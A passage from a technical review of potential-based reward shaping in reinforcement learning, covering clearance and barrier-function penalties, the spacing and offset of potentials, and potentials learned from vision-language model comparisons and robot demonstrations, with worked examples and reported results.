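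When chance is involved, a penalty sets how much reward a failure loses, but does not directly set how often failures happen. The robot always takes the shortcut when the penalty p is below 2.5 and always takes the detour when p is above 2.5. A designer who would accept the shortcut on one run in ten cannot get that mixture by adjusting p. At exactly 2.5, both routes are equally good, so every mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the shortcut.

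### Penalties for coming close

An agent incurs no penalty for failing whether it passes a metre from an obstacle or a millimetre from it. If the shortest path is also the quickest, the optimal agent will skim the obstacle. To keep the agent further away, the designer can penalise small margins directly.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target past two pillars. The arm did not sense the pillars, but they stood in roughly the same places in every run, so it could learn where they were. A penalty applied within 80 mm of a pillar's surface and grew with the square of the arm's intrusion into that zone. The penalty per step was about 1.15 at a clearance of 10 mm and 0.24 at 48 mm. Roboticists call such a penalty an artificial potential field. Hao points out that it is a plain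 penalty and not a difference in potential, so it changes the optimal policy, as intended.

Each version had 30 training runs with pillars 30 mm in radius. Hao then tested the trained arms on thicker pillars.

| Measure | Without the clearance penalty | With the clearance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest clearance from the training pillars | 9.6 mm | 47.9 mm |
| Length of path | 0.48 m | 0.57 m |
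| Safe arrivals, 30 mm pillars | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Safe arrivals, 55 mm pillars | 9.5% | 89.4% |

The arms with the clearance penalty took paths about 19% longer but had enough room when the pillars became thicker. Hao also tried raising the collision penalty instead, from 0.2 per step to 5 and then 10, but the average clearance was only 9.9 mm at 5 and 17.3 mm at 10. A larger collision penalty still gives no reason to pass the pillar at 50 mm when 10 mm is enough to avoid touching it.

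Collisions in this simulation did not end the run, and the arm could pass through a pillar. The low scores without the clearance penalty are partly due to this lack of consequences. The penalty's weight also needs tuning. When Hao doubled it, three of ten arms failed to learn to reach the target.

### Rewards based on barrier functions

Control engineers often describe safety with a barrier function h, which is positive inside a safe region and zero at its boundary. The margin is an example. To keep a system safe, they require that

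rate of change of h + c × h ≥ 0

for some positive constant c. A system with a large margin may approach the boundary quickly, one with a small margin has to approach slowly, and one at the boundary may not move outwards at all.

*Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) adds the left-hand side of this condition to the agent's reward. The result resembles a margin potential in that both reward an increase in h, but when the agent stays where it is, the shaping term subtracts (1 − γ)h per step, while the barrier reward adds c × h. With a margin of 3, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, waiting forever earns a total of −3 from shaping and +3 from the barrier reward. Every policy from that start receives the same −3, but only an agent that stays safe can receive the +3. Because this exceeds the reward of 1 for reaching a goal, such an agent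 may do best by never finishing its task.

This matters less when staying within limits is most of the task. Nilaksh and colleagues tested balancing and walking, in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. Agents with the barrier reward converged 1.4 to 2.8 times faster than those with the ordinary reward, and in the best cases their motors worked 50–60% as hard. Nilaksh and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety during or after training.

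*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about barrier terms in rewards generally. The agent still breaks the limits if their weight is too low, and becomes overcautious if it is too high. The review contrasts these reward terms with filters that apply the barrier condition while the system is running and correct any action that would violate it. Such a filter can restrain even an untrained agent, but it needs a valid barrier function and usually a model of how the system moves.

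## How the spacing of the numbers affects learning

Potentials that fit the same ranking share their optimal policies, but an agent may learn a task with one and fail with another. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in a crafting game modelled on Minecraft. The agent had to make a series of tools, and its only reward was 1 for harvesting grass at the end. States were ranked by how many steps of a written plan the agent had completed. When the potential grew exponentially with the number of completed steps, all ten agents solved the task reliably after 150,000 actions. When it grew by the same amount at each step, only one of ten solved the task, unreliably and near the end of 500,000 actions.

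### A potential as a starting estimate

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the agent's initial Q-values. The proof compares agent A, which receives the task reward r plus the shaping term and starts every Q-value at Q₀, with agent B, which receives only r but starts its Q-values for each state s at Q₀ + Φ(s).

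Suppose that B's entries still exceed A's by Φ(s) at some point in training, and both agents then take the same step. Q-learning moves an entry by a fixed fraction of its error, which is the new estimate minus the old one. B's error is

r + γ max (Q(next state, a′) + Φ(next state)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

where Q stands for A's entries. As in the Bellman equation, Φ(next state) can come out of the maximum:

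r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(next state, a′) − Q(s, a)

B's error equals A's error with the shaping term included, so both entries change by the same amount and B's remains Φ(s) higher than A's. For example, in the corridor with potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 4, A's first error for stepping right from s1 is the shaping term, 0.8. B's first error is 0.9 × 2 − 1, which is also 0.8.

The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between values within a state, because Φ(s) raises all of a state's values equally. Most agents choose this way, including those that use the common ε-greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value except for an occasional random one. The equivalence would fail for an agent that chose actions with probabilities proportional to their values. It would take actions worth 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, but adding 10 to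 both values would make the probabilities almost equal.

For an agent that stores its values in a table, then, shaping is equivalent to following Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge into the initial estimates. Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values directly in such cases because it is simpler. The equivalence also means that a designer who chooses the spacing between ranked states is making a first guess at V\*, and guesses that are too high affect learning differently from guesses that are too low.

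If the estimates are too high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it switches to actions it has not tried yet. If they are too low, the first action it tries may look better than the rest, so it keeps repeating that action. Wiewiora cites earlier results that the time to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task when estimates are below the optimal values, but grows only polynomially in deterministic tasks when they are optimistic. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a related finding that the learning speed of ε-greedy agents depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential.

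### Steps that earn the wrong sign

Suppose a designer numbers the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and uses the rank k as the potential. A step up then earns γ(k + 1) − k, which is positive only if

k < γ/(1 − γ)

When the potentials of consecutive ranks differ by 1, the agent receives a negative shaping reward for moving up one rank from any state whose potential is above γ/(1 − γ). This threshold is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

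A potential equal to −d, where d is the distance to the goal, has the opposite fault. Standing still earns a shaping reward of (1 − γ)d, which is positive everywhere except at the goal. Moving one step away from the goal earns (1 − γ)d − γ, which is positive once d exceeds the same threshold. The table shows both potentials for γ = 0.9.

| Potential | Current state | Step up the ranking | Standing still | Step back |
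|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank k | k = 5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Rank k | k = 9 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Rank k | k = 20 | −1.1 | −2 | −2.9 |
| Minus distance d | d = 5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Minus distance d | d = 9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minus distance d | d = 20 | 2.9 | 2 | 1.1 |

In every row, a step up earns more than standing still, which earns more than a step back, so an agent that had tried all three would choose correctly. The sign of the reward matters because a new agent has not tried them all, and its value estimates for untried actions are still zero. At rank 20, an agent that steps up receives −1.1 and prefers any untried action on its next visit. At a distance of 20, an agent that happens to step back first receives 1.1 and keeps stepping back until it finds a better action at random.

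If the potential is positive, a step to a higher-ranked state earns a positive reward only if it raises the potential by more than Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ. Doubling every potential doubles both the rise and the amount required, so a negative reward stays negative. Müller and Kudenko point out that if a potential varies continuously, some improvements will always be too small to earn a positive reward.

Even a short plan can have this problem when its steps lie many actions apart, because the agent receives −(1 − γ)Φ for each action in between. Müller and colleagues calculated how long an agent can wander after completing a plan step before these losses cancel its reward for that step. With γ = 0.99 and evenly spaced potentials, the agent can wander for 67 actions after moving from rank 1 to rank 2, but only 8 after moving from rank 10 to rank 11.

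Müller and colleagues saw the effect in a simulated household, where a robot had to collect keys, unlock doors and recharge itself before reaching a goal. Agents with evenly spaced potentials learned this task. When the researchers added ten useless steps to the start of the plan, which pushed the useful steps to higher ranks, these agents' success rate stayed at zero throughout training. Agents with exponentially spaced potentials still learned the task and learned to skip the useless steps.

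### Exponential spacing and its cost

An exponential potential has the form Φ = bᵏ, where the base b is greater than 1. A step up then earns

γbᵏ⁺¹ − bᵏ = bᵏ(γb − 1)

The reward for a step forward is positive at every rank if b is above 1/γ, while standing still and stepping back always earn negative rewards. The time an agent can wander before it uses up its reward no longer depends on the rank. With γ = 0.99 and b = 32, the base Müller and colleagues used, it is 343 actions at every step of the plan.

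When b = 1/γ, the potential has the same spacing as V\* in the corridor, because the optimal value of cell k is 0.9⁴⁻ᵏ = 0.9⁴ × (1/0.9)ᵏ. Each step up between cells then earns zero, so in a new agent's table of zeros, a correct step has the same value as an untried one. A base above 1/γ makes the gaps wider than those in V\*, so correct steps earn a positive reward.

Müller and colleagues tested several bases in the household task. Agents with a base b at or below 1/γ never solved it within 500,000 actions, although 40% of unshaped agents did. Agents with higher bases reached success rates between 80% and 100%. The low bases may have done worse than no shaping because shaping with a potential is equivalent to using it as the initial values. Müller and colleagues scaled the potential at the top of the plan to 1, the goal reward, and with a base of 1.01 even the lowest ranks have potentials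 close to 1. The agent therefore starts with high value estimates for every state and has to lower them one by one.

Exponential spacing has the drawback of spreading the potentials over a wide range. At b = 1.2, a climb of fifty ranks multiplies the potential by about 9,100. If the top potential is 0.9, below a goal reward of 1, and γ = 0.9, the last step up earns a shaping reward of 0.06 and the first earns about 0.000008. The agent can barely detect the guidance at the start of the task, where it has the furthest to go. Evenly spaced potentials with the same top would give 0.016 for the first step, but a negative reward for every step up that starts above rank 9.

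Müller and colleagues could use a base as high as 32 because their agents stored values in tables. An ε-greedy agent prefers an entry of a quadrillionth to zero as readily as it prefers an entry of 1 to zero. A neural network's estimates are seldom accurate enough to distinguish such small differences, so a designer who uses one should keep the base only slightly above what the task requires. With γ = 0.99 and one action per rank, a base of 1.02 is enough, and fifty ranks then span a factor of only 2.7.

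In their 2025 experiments, Müller and Kudenko again used a base of 32, but first scaled the ranking to run from 0 to 1. On a 25 × 25 grid, where the furthest cell is 48 steps from the goal, this multiplies the potential by about 1.075 per step. With γ = 0.95, the minimum factor is about 1.053.

### Matching the potential to the starting values

Whether a reward encourages an agent depends on what its table already contains. If every entry starts at Q₀, the first update of an ordinary step compares the total reward plus γQ₀ with Q₀. The entry rises only if

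total reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

Müller and Kudenko require every step up the ranking to pass this test and every other ordinary step to fail it. With r as the task reward for an ordinary step, and s′ ranked above s, this gives three conditions:

- Stepping up from s to s′: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀
- Stepping down from s′ to s: r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s′) < (1 − γ)Q₀
- Staying in s: r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q₀

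A task with a reward of −1 per step easily breaks the first condition. If Q₀ = 0 and the potentials lie between 0 and 1, a step up earns at most −1 + γ, so no step can look encouraging. The remedy is the same shift as in Cart Pole, which adds b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential and so b to the reward for each ordinary step. Here b is an offset, not the base of an exponential. The three conditions lose their dependence on r and Q₀ if

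b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

Müller and Kudenko tested the formula on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. They used Manhattan distance, which ranks every cell of an open grid correctly. The agents were ε-greedy Q-learners with 5% random actions, a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Each trained for 250,000 steps, in runs of at most 250 steps, and each result is an average over five agents. The formula gives these offsets for the two task rewards and three starting values in the experiment:

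| Task reward | Q₀ = −1 | Q₀ = 0 | Q₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −1 for every step | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |

When the only reward was at the goal, agents converged quickly if the offset matched the starting value and did not converge in time if it didn't. Every agent had the same correct ranking of the cells, so the difference in learning came from the constant offset.

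Wiewiora's result helps explain the pattern, because it implies that an agent with starting value Q₀ and the matching offset is equivalent to an unshaped agent that starts at Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ). This expression doesn't depend on Q₀, so the three matched agents in each row of the table learn identically. The term r/(1 − γ) is the return from never reaching the goal, which is 0 in the first row and −20 in the second. The matched agent's initial values are equivalent to this return plus a small amount that is larger for higher-ranked states.

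With a reward of −1 for every step, only the matching offset allowed fast learning, and even then some of the five agents converged quickly while others never did. An offset of 1 lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, so the step into a state with a potential of zero earns a bonus of about 20. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero wherever a run stopped, including at the time limit. Some agents therefore received the bonus in an ordinary cell where time had run out, and kept returning to that cell. Keeping the cell's usual potential at the time limit, and adding the estimated value of continuing, should remove this bonus.

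Some agents with the wrong offset also began to improve late in training. Initial value estimates of zero are optimistic when every step gives a reward of -1, so these agents explored systematically and made up for some of the misleading guidance.

The offset matters even if the designer knows V\* and uses it as the potential. Correct actions then earn exactly 0 and all others earn less. In a 25 × 25 grid, agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly but were unsteady, because a correct action's estimate stays at 0 and looks the same as an untried one. Müller and Kudenko print 0.01 as the best starting value, but a minus sign is probably missing, because they explain its success by calling it pessimistic about the correct actions, which fits a value slightly below zero. With γ = 0.95, the first correct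 step moves an estimate of 0.01 towards 0.0095, which makes the correct action look worse than untried ones. It moves an estimate of −0.01 towards −0.0095, which makes the action look better.

### How large the potential may be

The step into a terminal state limits the size of the potential, because the agent gives back its whole potential there. If the goal gives a reward of r_goal, entering it earns r_goal − Φ(s). Entering any other terminal state earns r − Φ(s). Müller and Kudenko want the first to encourage the agent and the second to discourage it, which requires

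r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q₀

With Q₀ = 0 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the potential has to lie between 0 and 1. With −1 for every step, including the last, both limits are −1 and no potential satisfies them. Shaping cannot make the goal more attractive than other terminal states if the task reward treats them alike. (For other starting values, the limits need a correction. A terminal state has a value of zero, not Q₀, so the reward for entering it should be compared with Q₀ itself instead of (1 − γ)Q₀.)

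These limits leave little room for an offset. Lowering the potentials by 20 satisfies the conditions for ordinary steps but breaks the lower limit, which is why the agents on the grid could treat a time limit as an exit. In Mountain Car, where every step also has a reward of −1, the formula gives an offset of 1, which produced the best policies. In Cart Pole, where every step has a reward of 1, the formula gives −1, and offsets at or below zero worked. In the published extended abstract, Müller and Kudenko reverse the signs for Cart Pole, which contradicts their own formula.

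Müller and Kudenko kept the potential learned from image comparisons between 0 and 0.9 by using a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value within fixed bounds. But a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so progress there changes the potential very little. With γ = 0.99, an agent at a potential of 0.8 must raise the potential by more than about 0.008 in one step to earn a positive shaping reward.

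### Step penalties, action gaps and foresight

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) asked more generally why agents learn faster from some rewards than from others with the same optimal policy. They generated about ten million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. About 5,000 of them made the intended policy optimal. Over 10,000 steps, Q-learning agents trained on these rewards differed widely in how often they preferred the correct action.

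Shaping does not change the action gap, the difference in optimal value between the best and second-best actions in a state. A large gap makes the best action easier to recognise despite errors in the estimates, but a change in the gap cannot explain why the spacing affects learning.

Sowerby and colleagues compared two rewards in a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The smallest action gap was about 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal, and about 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal. Agents learned faster with the penalty. The penalty is equivalent to a goal reward of 20 shaped with a potential of 20 in every state except the goal, where the potential is 0. Each ordinary step then earns 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1, and entering the goal earns 20 − 20 = 0. The gap is 20 times as large only because the equivalent goal reward is 20 times as large.

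Multiplying every reward and starting value by 20 does not change the choices of a tabular ε-greedy agent. The step penalty must therefore have helped through its constant potential, which is equivalent to starting the table with optimistic values. An agent with a goal reward of 1 and a table that starts at 1 would learn just as fast. This fits a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons, which Sowerby and colleagues recount. When the table starts at zero, Q-learning can take exponential time with a goal reward, but with a step penalty the time grows at most with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

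Optimistic starting values helped in the chain, where the agents had no ranking to follow and trying everything was their best way to find the goal. A starting value of 1 hurt in Müller and Kudenko's grid because it made the agents try everything even though they had a correct ranking. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.95, a visit that earns nothing lowers a table entry only from 1 to 0.995.

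Sowerby and colleagues also measured how much foresight an agent needs under a given reward. A reward's "subjective discount" is the lowest discount factor an agent could use with the intended policy staying optimal at every value from the task's own discount factor down to that one. A lower subjective discount means that the agent can ignore more of the distant future. Shaping can lower the subjective discount and shorten the reward horizon, but it cannot widen the action gap.

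In the same chain, Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state. When all subgoals had the same reward, the subjective discount was about 0.95, no lower than the task's own discount, and agents learned more slowly than with only a step penalty and a goal reward. When the rewards rose towards the goal, the subjective discount fell to 0.82 and agents learned much faster. These were ordinary rewards for being in a state, not differences in potential, but exponential spacing has the same rising pattern because each step up earns b times as much as the one before. This offsets the effect of discounting on evenly spaced ranks.

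### Agents without a table

Wiewiora's equivalence assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A neural network has no such entries, and an update for one state also changes its estimates for others. Müller and Kudenko found that their untrained networks usually gave values between −1 and 1. They did not try to match the offset to these values, because the estimate for an unvisited state may change before the agent reaches it. Shaping is more useful with a network than with a table, since the designer cannot simply write the potential into the network's starting values.

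Correcting the sign of the reward for standing still does not always help such agents. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used PPO, a method that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the values of states. Some of their agents got stuck in loops, and the negative potential seemed a likely cause because it gave the agent a positive reward at almost every step. Without discounting, a failed agent's timed-out run collected a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for a run that reached the goal.

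Raising the potential by 1 changed the shaping reward from positive to negative but did not cure the loops, which occurred in 47% of test runs on average, compared with 41% before, a difference well within chance. Among the agents that learned, shaping now subtracted 0.61 to 0.85 from the return of a timed-out run and only 0.10 to 0.16 from that of a successful run. A critic that had already learned that shaping shifts values by Φ would give PPO the same errors as without shaping, but a new critic has to learn this shift from what the agent can see.

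Shaping with exact optimal values does not guarantee faster learning either. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated game between a broker and a trader whose optimal values, V\*, can be calculated. In each of five pairs of networks, one trained with PPO on the ordinary reward and the other on the reward shaped with V\*, with the same starting weights and market movements. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five pairs improved. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Shaping also increased the spread of the rewards for single steps by about 75%. Random market movements change V\* from one step to the next, and the shaping term adds those changes to the reward, so even a correct action's shaped reward is zero only on average.

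Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate of the optimal values as the potential, so the spacing adjusts as the agent learns and nobody has to choose the numbers by hand. They prove that the method converges for agents that store their values in a table, and report faster training on Atari games. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that it helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. The method uses no ranking from the designer, so an agent that has never reached the goal gets no hint of where to look.

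## Rankings learned from comparisons and demonstrations

A designer can number the cells of a corridor by hand, but there are too many possible camera images of a robot arm reaching for a drawer to number them all. A program can learn to score the images from judgements about which of two shows more progress, or from videos of successful runs. It can then score images that nobody has ranked, and these scores can serve as potentials.

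*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such programs and sorts them by output. Some score each state, some predict how much a move changes progress, some rank states or whole runs, and some write a reward function as code. Only a score can be used directly as a potential. Predicted changes first have to be added up, and a ranking has to be converted into scores.

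### From comparisons to scores

The usual conversion is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each state i a score rᵢ and assumes that a labeller picks i over j with probability

P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

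A program fits the scores by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is −log of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. The model also works when the choices form a cycle. If a labeller always picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, the best fit gives all three the same score.

If a labeller picks i over j in a share p of their comparisons, the gap that fits this pair best is

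rᵢ − rⱼ = log(p / (1 − p))

The spacing of the scores therefore reflects how consistently labellers choose, which may have little to do with how much progress separates the states. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer. In state A its gripper is beside the handle, in B it holds the handle, and in C the drawer is slightly open. A and B look alike on camera, so labellers pick B over A only 60% of the time, but they pick C over B 99% of the time. The score then rises by 0.41 from A to B and by 4.60 from B to C. Grasping the handle may be the hardest part of the task, yet it raises the score by less than a tenth as much as the first pull.

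When labellers always agree on which of two states is better, no finite gap between the states' scores fits best. The gap keeps growing during training, so its size depends on when training stops.

### Potentials from a vision language model

Müller and Kudenko use Bradley–Terry scores in VLM-PBRS, which learns a potential from a vision language model (a model that takes images and text as input). The designer supplies only a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." The method then works as follows.

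1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without guidance while the program stores camera images.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of stored images and gives each pair to the vision language model with the goal. The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ, then answers 0 if the first is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.
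3. A neural network learns a score r for each image from the labels, using the Bradley–Terry loss and ignoring the answers of −1.
4. The potential is Φ = 0.9 × sigmoid(r), or zero at a terminal state.
5. The program recalculates the shaping reward of every step in the replay buffer, the record of past steps from which the agent learns.

A run of a million steps uses about 5,000 labels.

The sigmoid makes the gaps between potentials depend on the overall level of the scores, which the comparisons don't determine. With scores of 0, 0.41 and 5.00, the three drawer states have potentials of 0.45, 0.54 and 0.89, and at γ = 0.99 the grasp gets a shaping reward of 0.085. Adding 4 to every score fits the comparisons equally well, but it moves the potentials near the flat end of the sigmoid, to 0.884, 0.889 and 0.900. The grasp then gets −0.004.

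Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, four from the Meta-World benchmark and three from Franka Kitchen, where many other objects clutter the view. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step in which the target object was in its goal position. To measure label quality, they took 100 images per task from expert runs and had the model compare every ordered pair. Always choosing the image in the same position would score 0.495, because one pair in a hundred compares an image with itself.

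| Task | Label accuracy | Learning with VLM-PBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.753 | Better than sparse reward |
| Top burner | 0.702 | Better than sparse reward |
| Light switch | 0.604 | Better than sparse reward |
| Button press | 0.594 | Better than sparse and hand-designed rewards |
| Window open | 0.547 | Better than sparse reward |
| Door open | 0.485 | Slightly better than sparse reward |
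| Drawer open | 0.477 | Slightly better than sparse reward |

Each result comes from five training runs. Another baseline, RL-VLM-F, adds the learned score to the reward instead of using it as a potential. It did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning a good policy on the button, burner and light switch tasks. This is the difference one would expect between errors in a reward and errors in a potential. The comparison with sparse reward is harder to interpret because the sparse-reward agents also used a replay buffer five times as large.

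When labelling the Meta-World tasks, the vision language model picked the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons. Since the program presents pairs in random order, similar pairs often receive opposite labels, and the Bradley–Terry loss pulls the scores of the states in each pair together. A small gap in scores can therefore result from this bias, even when the states are far apart.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model on the door task with a program that knew the true distances and gave wrong labels at a fixed rate. They ran each setting 20 times. Learning sped up once accuracy reached 0.6. With accuracy below 0.5, agents tended to start more slowly than unshaped ones but still learned the task, even when every label was wrong. They eventually did better than the unshaped agents, which Müller and Kudenko tentatively attribute to better exploration.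 A potential that is positive everywhere could have this effect however it ranks the states, because for an agent that stores its values in a table, adding the potential is equivalent to raising the starting values.

### Later frames as more advanced

Videos of successful runs provide a ranking if later frames count as more advanced. A common label for each frame is the share of the video that has elapsed, so a frame 30 seconds into a 60-second video gets 0.5. A network then learns to predict the label from the image. No one has to compare frames by hand, and the labels have a definite scale from 0 to 1.

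However, the scale measures the demonstrator's elapsed time. Zhang and colleagues point out that reaching a subgoal can advance a task suddenly, while searching or careful alignment can take a long time with little visible progress. Suppose a robot reaches a hole after 20 seconds, pauses above it until second 40 and finishes inserting a peg at second 50. The images from the pause look the same, but their labels rise from 0.4 to 0.8. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict about 0.6 for all of them.

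Labeling frames by elapsed time causes a worse problem when the robot undoes its own work. Suppose a robot lifts a cup at second 10 of a 40-second video, drops it at second 20, and picks it up again at second 30. The labels run from 0.25 to 0.5 while the robot first holds the cup, and from 0.5 to 0.75 while the cup lies on the table again. A network that sees several recent frames can distinguish a dropped cup from one the robot has not yet touched, so it may learn that dropping the cup is progress.

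### Shortest paths through demonstrations

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Actions Contribute Equally*, replace elapsed time with a distance to success. Their method, PRIME, combines many demonstrations into one graph. Each recorded moment is a node with its camera images and gripper position. Edges join consecutive moments of a demonstration, and moments from different demonstrations if the gripper positions are close and the images similar. An edge's length is mainly the distance the gripper has to move. A shortest-path search then finds each node's distance to a successful end state.

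A pause leaves this distance unchanged, and a drift away from the hole increases it. If one demonstration contains a detour, the shortest path can switch to another demonstration that avoided it, provided the robot can make the switch. Wang and colleagues tested this by having the robot carry out such moves for 20 new demonstrations, and over 99.4% of the moves were feasible.

They also tested the ranking on images from a difficult peg-insertion task. In 120 pairs, the images showed clearly different stages of the task. PRIME ordered all of these pairs correctly, while ordering by elapsed time was correct for 73.3%. Another 120 pairs differed only in a small but decisive detail, such as whether the peg was directly above the hole or slightly to the side. PRIME ordered 92.5% of these correctly, compared with 70.0% when ordering by elapsed time.

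Wang and colleagues used the distances for imitation learning on a real robot. The program copied demonstrated actions more often if they brought the robot closer to success. The table shows success rates over 30 trials after training on demonstrations with many mistakes.

| Task | Copying all actions equally | Favouring progress in elapsed time | Favouring progress in PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 86.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
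| Peg | 33.3% | 16.7% | 73.3% |
| Peg, harder version | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Charger | 10.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Ranking states by elapsed time did worse than using no ranking. These agents received no rewards, so the table is evidence about the quality of the rankings, not about shaping.

Wang and colleagues used the distance in a reward in simulation, where agents trained for two million steps. The average success rate was 67.4% with PRIME, 60.8% with elapsed time and 54.0% with sparse reward. With only three runs per reward and a spread of about six points between runs, PRIME's advantage over elapsed time could be due to chance.

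### Comparisons within a failed run

A shortest path needs demonstrations that cover the relevant states. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps elapsed time as the label for clean successes and adds comparisons from runs where something went wrong. Annotators mark where the robot stalls, loses progress and later regains it, loses progress for good, or stops advancing until the recording ends. If a cup slips from the gripper, the frames after the slip must score lower than the frame before it, but annotators don't have to decide how much lower.

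The training loss does contain a number for this. For a loss of progress that the robot never regains, the penalty on a later frame is

(max(0, p − p_ref + 0.1))²

where p is the predicted progress in that frame and p_ref is the prediction just before the loss. If p_ref is 0.6, a prediction of 0.55 has a penalty of 0.0025, and any prediction of 0.5 or below has none. The margin of 0.1 is a training setting, so the size of the predicted drop is no more a measurement of lost progress than a Bradley–Terry gap is.

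Nie and colleagues kept about 73,000 of nearly 100,000 recordings of real robots. A language model and human annotators labelled the events independently. Their labels for the main type of event matched in 87.6% of the 8,146 recordings checked, all from one source. The finished model predicts progress on a scale from 0 to 1, using the instruction, the first image, the five latest frames and, where available, an image of the goal. It stays fixed while the agent learns.

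They tested it on four groups of ten tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table shows the average success rates over five runs per task. Robometer, like Robo-Dopamine, estimates progress from images.

| Potential | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
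| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

All three models supplied a potential for the same shaping term, so the differences between them come from the potentials, though Robo-Dopamine had only one demonstration per task to adapt to, while the other two had 200 recordings per group. A learned potential did not always help. Compared with no shaping, Robometer's potential lowered the success rate by ten percentage points in the Goal group and about three in the Spatial group, and Robo-Dopamine's lowered it by about two in the Goal group. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, Event2Reward raised the average success rate from 23.3% with sparse reward to 60.0% on three insertion tasks, and from 66.7% to 90.0% on three tasks of moving objects or pressing buttons.

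Nie and colleagues also compared their labels with judgements about whole runs. On four tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 19.6% with elapsed time alone and 36.7% when they added comparisons within runs. Adding comparisons between successful and failed runs gave 19.4%, although the model had learned to pick the successful run in 95% of new pairs. Knowing that a run failed doesn't reveal when it went wrong, and a shaping term needs that information at every step.

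### An order with almost no spread

Müller and Kudenko noticed that contradictory labels can push the learned scores closer together. They consider this harmless because, with sparse rewards, "only the order of shaping rewards matters". This is true of a single choice between moves with deterministic outcomes, because the shaping terms for all moves from a state subtract the same Φ(s), so a move to a higher-ranked state always gets a larger shaping reward. But the order does not determine how large a shaping reward is relative to the goal reward or a network's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko themselves add that shaping rewards should be smaller than the goal reward.

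In one experiment relevant to the remark, Nie and colleagues continued training a progress model on only the comparisons within runs, without using elapsed time.

| Labels in continued training | Correct comparisons after a lasting loss | Average range of predictions in a run | Average success during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 41.6% | 0.593 | 19.6% |
| Comparisons within runs | 58.9% | 0.002 | 8.3% |
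| Both | 54.5% | 0.510 | 36.7% |

The model trained on comparisons alone ordered the most pairs correctly, but its predictions were almost constant, and agents did worse with it than with sparse reward, which gave 14.9%. A change in potential of 0.002 is tiny compared with a goal reward of 1. The test doesn't isolate the effect of such small changes, though, because the model's ordering was also far from correct, with an accuracy of 58.9%, and nothing in this stage of training taught it that progress rises during a normal run.

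A fairer test changes only the scale. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to name subgoals for a task and used the potential

Φ = η × (number of subgoals reached in order)

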